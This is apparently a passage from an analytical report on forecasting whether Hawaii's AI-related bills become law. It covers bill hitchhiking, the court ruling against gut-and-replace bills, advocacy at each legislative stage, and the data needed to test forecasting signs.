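The Affordable Care Act of 2010 shows how much a bill can absorb from other bills. It began as a seven-page House bill proposing mortgage help for military personnel, and the final law ran to 900 pages. Researchers traced hundreds of its passages to other bills, including a nursing home measure from a Republican, although no Republican voted for the act.

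Counting hitchhiking also changes who seems effective. *More Effective Than We Thought*, by Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, found that it made lawmaking look less partisan and less dominated by leaders. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a later working paper by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues on 30 years of Congress, found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, but that the members who pass their own bills are also the ones who succeed at hitchhiking. Both papers can be right if hitchhiking gives more members some success while leaving the most effective members at the top.

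Half is probably too high for Hawaii. Congress enacts huge must-pass bills every year, while Hawaii's constitution requires a bill's title to express its subject and its conference rules normally forbid merging bills. Still, Yamachika warned in April 2026 that conferees could revive dead tax proposals inside live bills. Proposals can also return through the budget, which gave the Aloha Intelligence Institute $2 million after the bills to create it had died.

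Text matching can also overstate how much of a bill survived. SB 3001 repeats HB 1782's findings almost word for word, so software would easily match the two bills, but findings impose no duties. SB 3001 omits the earlier bill's protection plans, risk summaries and age checks, so an advocate who wanted them should still count HB 1782 as a loss.

#### Gut and replace

Legislators sometimes delete a bill's contents and insert unrelated text, a practice called gut and replace. Hawaii's Supreme Court restricted it in 2021, in a case about a bill titled "Relating to Public Safety." Nakayama (2021), in *League of Women Voters of Honolulu v. State*, the court's opinion, describes what happened to it:

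1. In early 2018, the Senate passed SB 2858, which required yearly reports on how released prisoners fared.
2. In March, a House committee heard testimony that largely supported the bill. It then replaced the contents with a requirement for hurricane shelters in new state buildings, taken from a House bill.
3. Some witnesses asked the next committee to restore the original subject. It passed the shelter text unchanged.
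4. A conference committee narrowed the requirement to new public schools, and both chambers passed the bill on May 1. The Senate had given the hurricane version only one reading.

The League of Women Voters of Honolulu and Common Cause sued over SB 2858. The state argued that the legislature's own rules let it read bills by number and title, so the bill's three readings counted regardless of what its text contained. A lower court agreed, but the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court reversed 3–2 and voided the law. It held that the three readings in each chamber must start again when an amendment changes a bill's purpose so much that it no longer relates to the bill as introduced. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court rules against 'gut and replace' bills* (2021) reports that the ruling applies to future lawmaking and leaves other past laws in place.

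Ten days later, Yamachika (2021), in *NOT the End of Gut-n-Replace*, predicted that the practice would survive. The rule still lets legislators replace a bill's text with related text, or insert unrelated text early enough to hold the readings again. It restricts them most in the last days of a session, when there is no time for three more readings in each chamber. In conference, they could probably turn one chatbot bill into a different one, but they could not turn a prison reporting bill into a chatbot bill.

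Illinois turned a bill on predatory loans into its frontier model law in 2026. Hawaii would have required new readings for such a change. An advocate in Hawaii should therefore watch live bills on related subjects most closely, especially in April, while in Illinois almost any dormant bill could become an AI bill.

### Using the forecast at each stage

A forecast is most useful for deciding where to put effort. Suppose an advocate's work can multiply a bill's odds of becoming law by 1.5. That raises the chance from 10% to about 14% at introduction, from 47% to 57% at crossover, and from 97% to 98% on the governor's desk. The gain is largest when the outcome is closest to even, although persuading one committee chair in January may take much less work than persuading a conference committee in April.

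In January and February, most of the risk to a Hawaii bill comes from the chairs who control hearings. Because each bill has a 10% chance of passing, an advocate has good reason to support several versions of a policy and ask each chair for a hearing. Opponents often don't need to act, since most bills will fail without them.

After crossover, a bill's chance of passing is high enough to justify detailed work on its definitions and enforcement. Advocates can still testify in the second chamber, which is their last chance to put objections on the record before conference.

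During conference, advocates have to follow many bills at once. On the last day of the 2025 conferences, Brian Miyamoto of the Hawaii Farm Bureau was tracking 20 pending farm bills. By 10 a.m., he had been to five meetings that took up 13 of them. Three had a conference draft, two had stalled, and conferees had postponed the other eight until later in the day. At that point, an advocate can learn far more from a missing conferee or an unsigned release than from the drafts.

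Once a bill reaches the governor, the veto deadlines can also indicate whether it will become law. In 2026, Governor Green had until June 30 to notify the legislature of bills he might veto and until July 15 to act on those passed at the end of the session. Any bill left off the June 30 notice would become law even without his signature. Green signed SB 3001 on July 14, but its absence from the notice had shown two weeks earlier that it would become law.

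Advocates should also check their forecasts. They can record each bill's estimated chance of becoming law at every stage and see, after a few sessions, whether about half the bills rated at 50% became law. A handful of AI bills each year is too few for this, so the record should include bills on other subjects.

### Data that could test the signs

Measuring these ratios would require a data set that records when each sign appeared, because an amendment made in the final bargain cannot be used to predict that bargain. For every bill, it would need each dated version of the text, every referral and hearing, the votes, the testimony for and against, and any public statement by the governor. It would also need to include the bills that died, so that they could be compared with bills that were alive at the same stage.

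Readers would then sort each amendment by type, for instance as a study substitute or a deletion of enforcement. Two people should do this separately without knowing what happened to the bill, since knowing that it passed could make its amendments look like sensible compromises. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that might help by scoring how strongly an AI policy emphasizes each of five goals, including safety and civil rights. But the tool doesn't predict whether a bill will pass, and it could easily miss a change as small as the "or" that became "and" in SB 3001.

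The data would also link each dead bill to any law that reused its text, with findings and duties compared separately. Preece has combined sponsorship, amendments and reused text to measure the work of members of Congress, but the method still needs a version for state legislatures that follows policies instead of members.

The number of bills also limits what researchers can detect. With Hawaii's 685 crossover bills from one year, they could detect a sign that appears in a third of the bills and raises the chance of success by about 12 percentage points. With twenty AI bills, half with the sign and half without, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 60 points or more. They would therefore have to estimate the ratios from bills on all subjects, then check over several sessions whether AI bills follow the same pattern.
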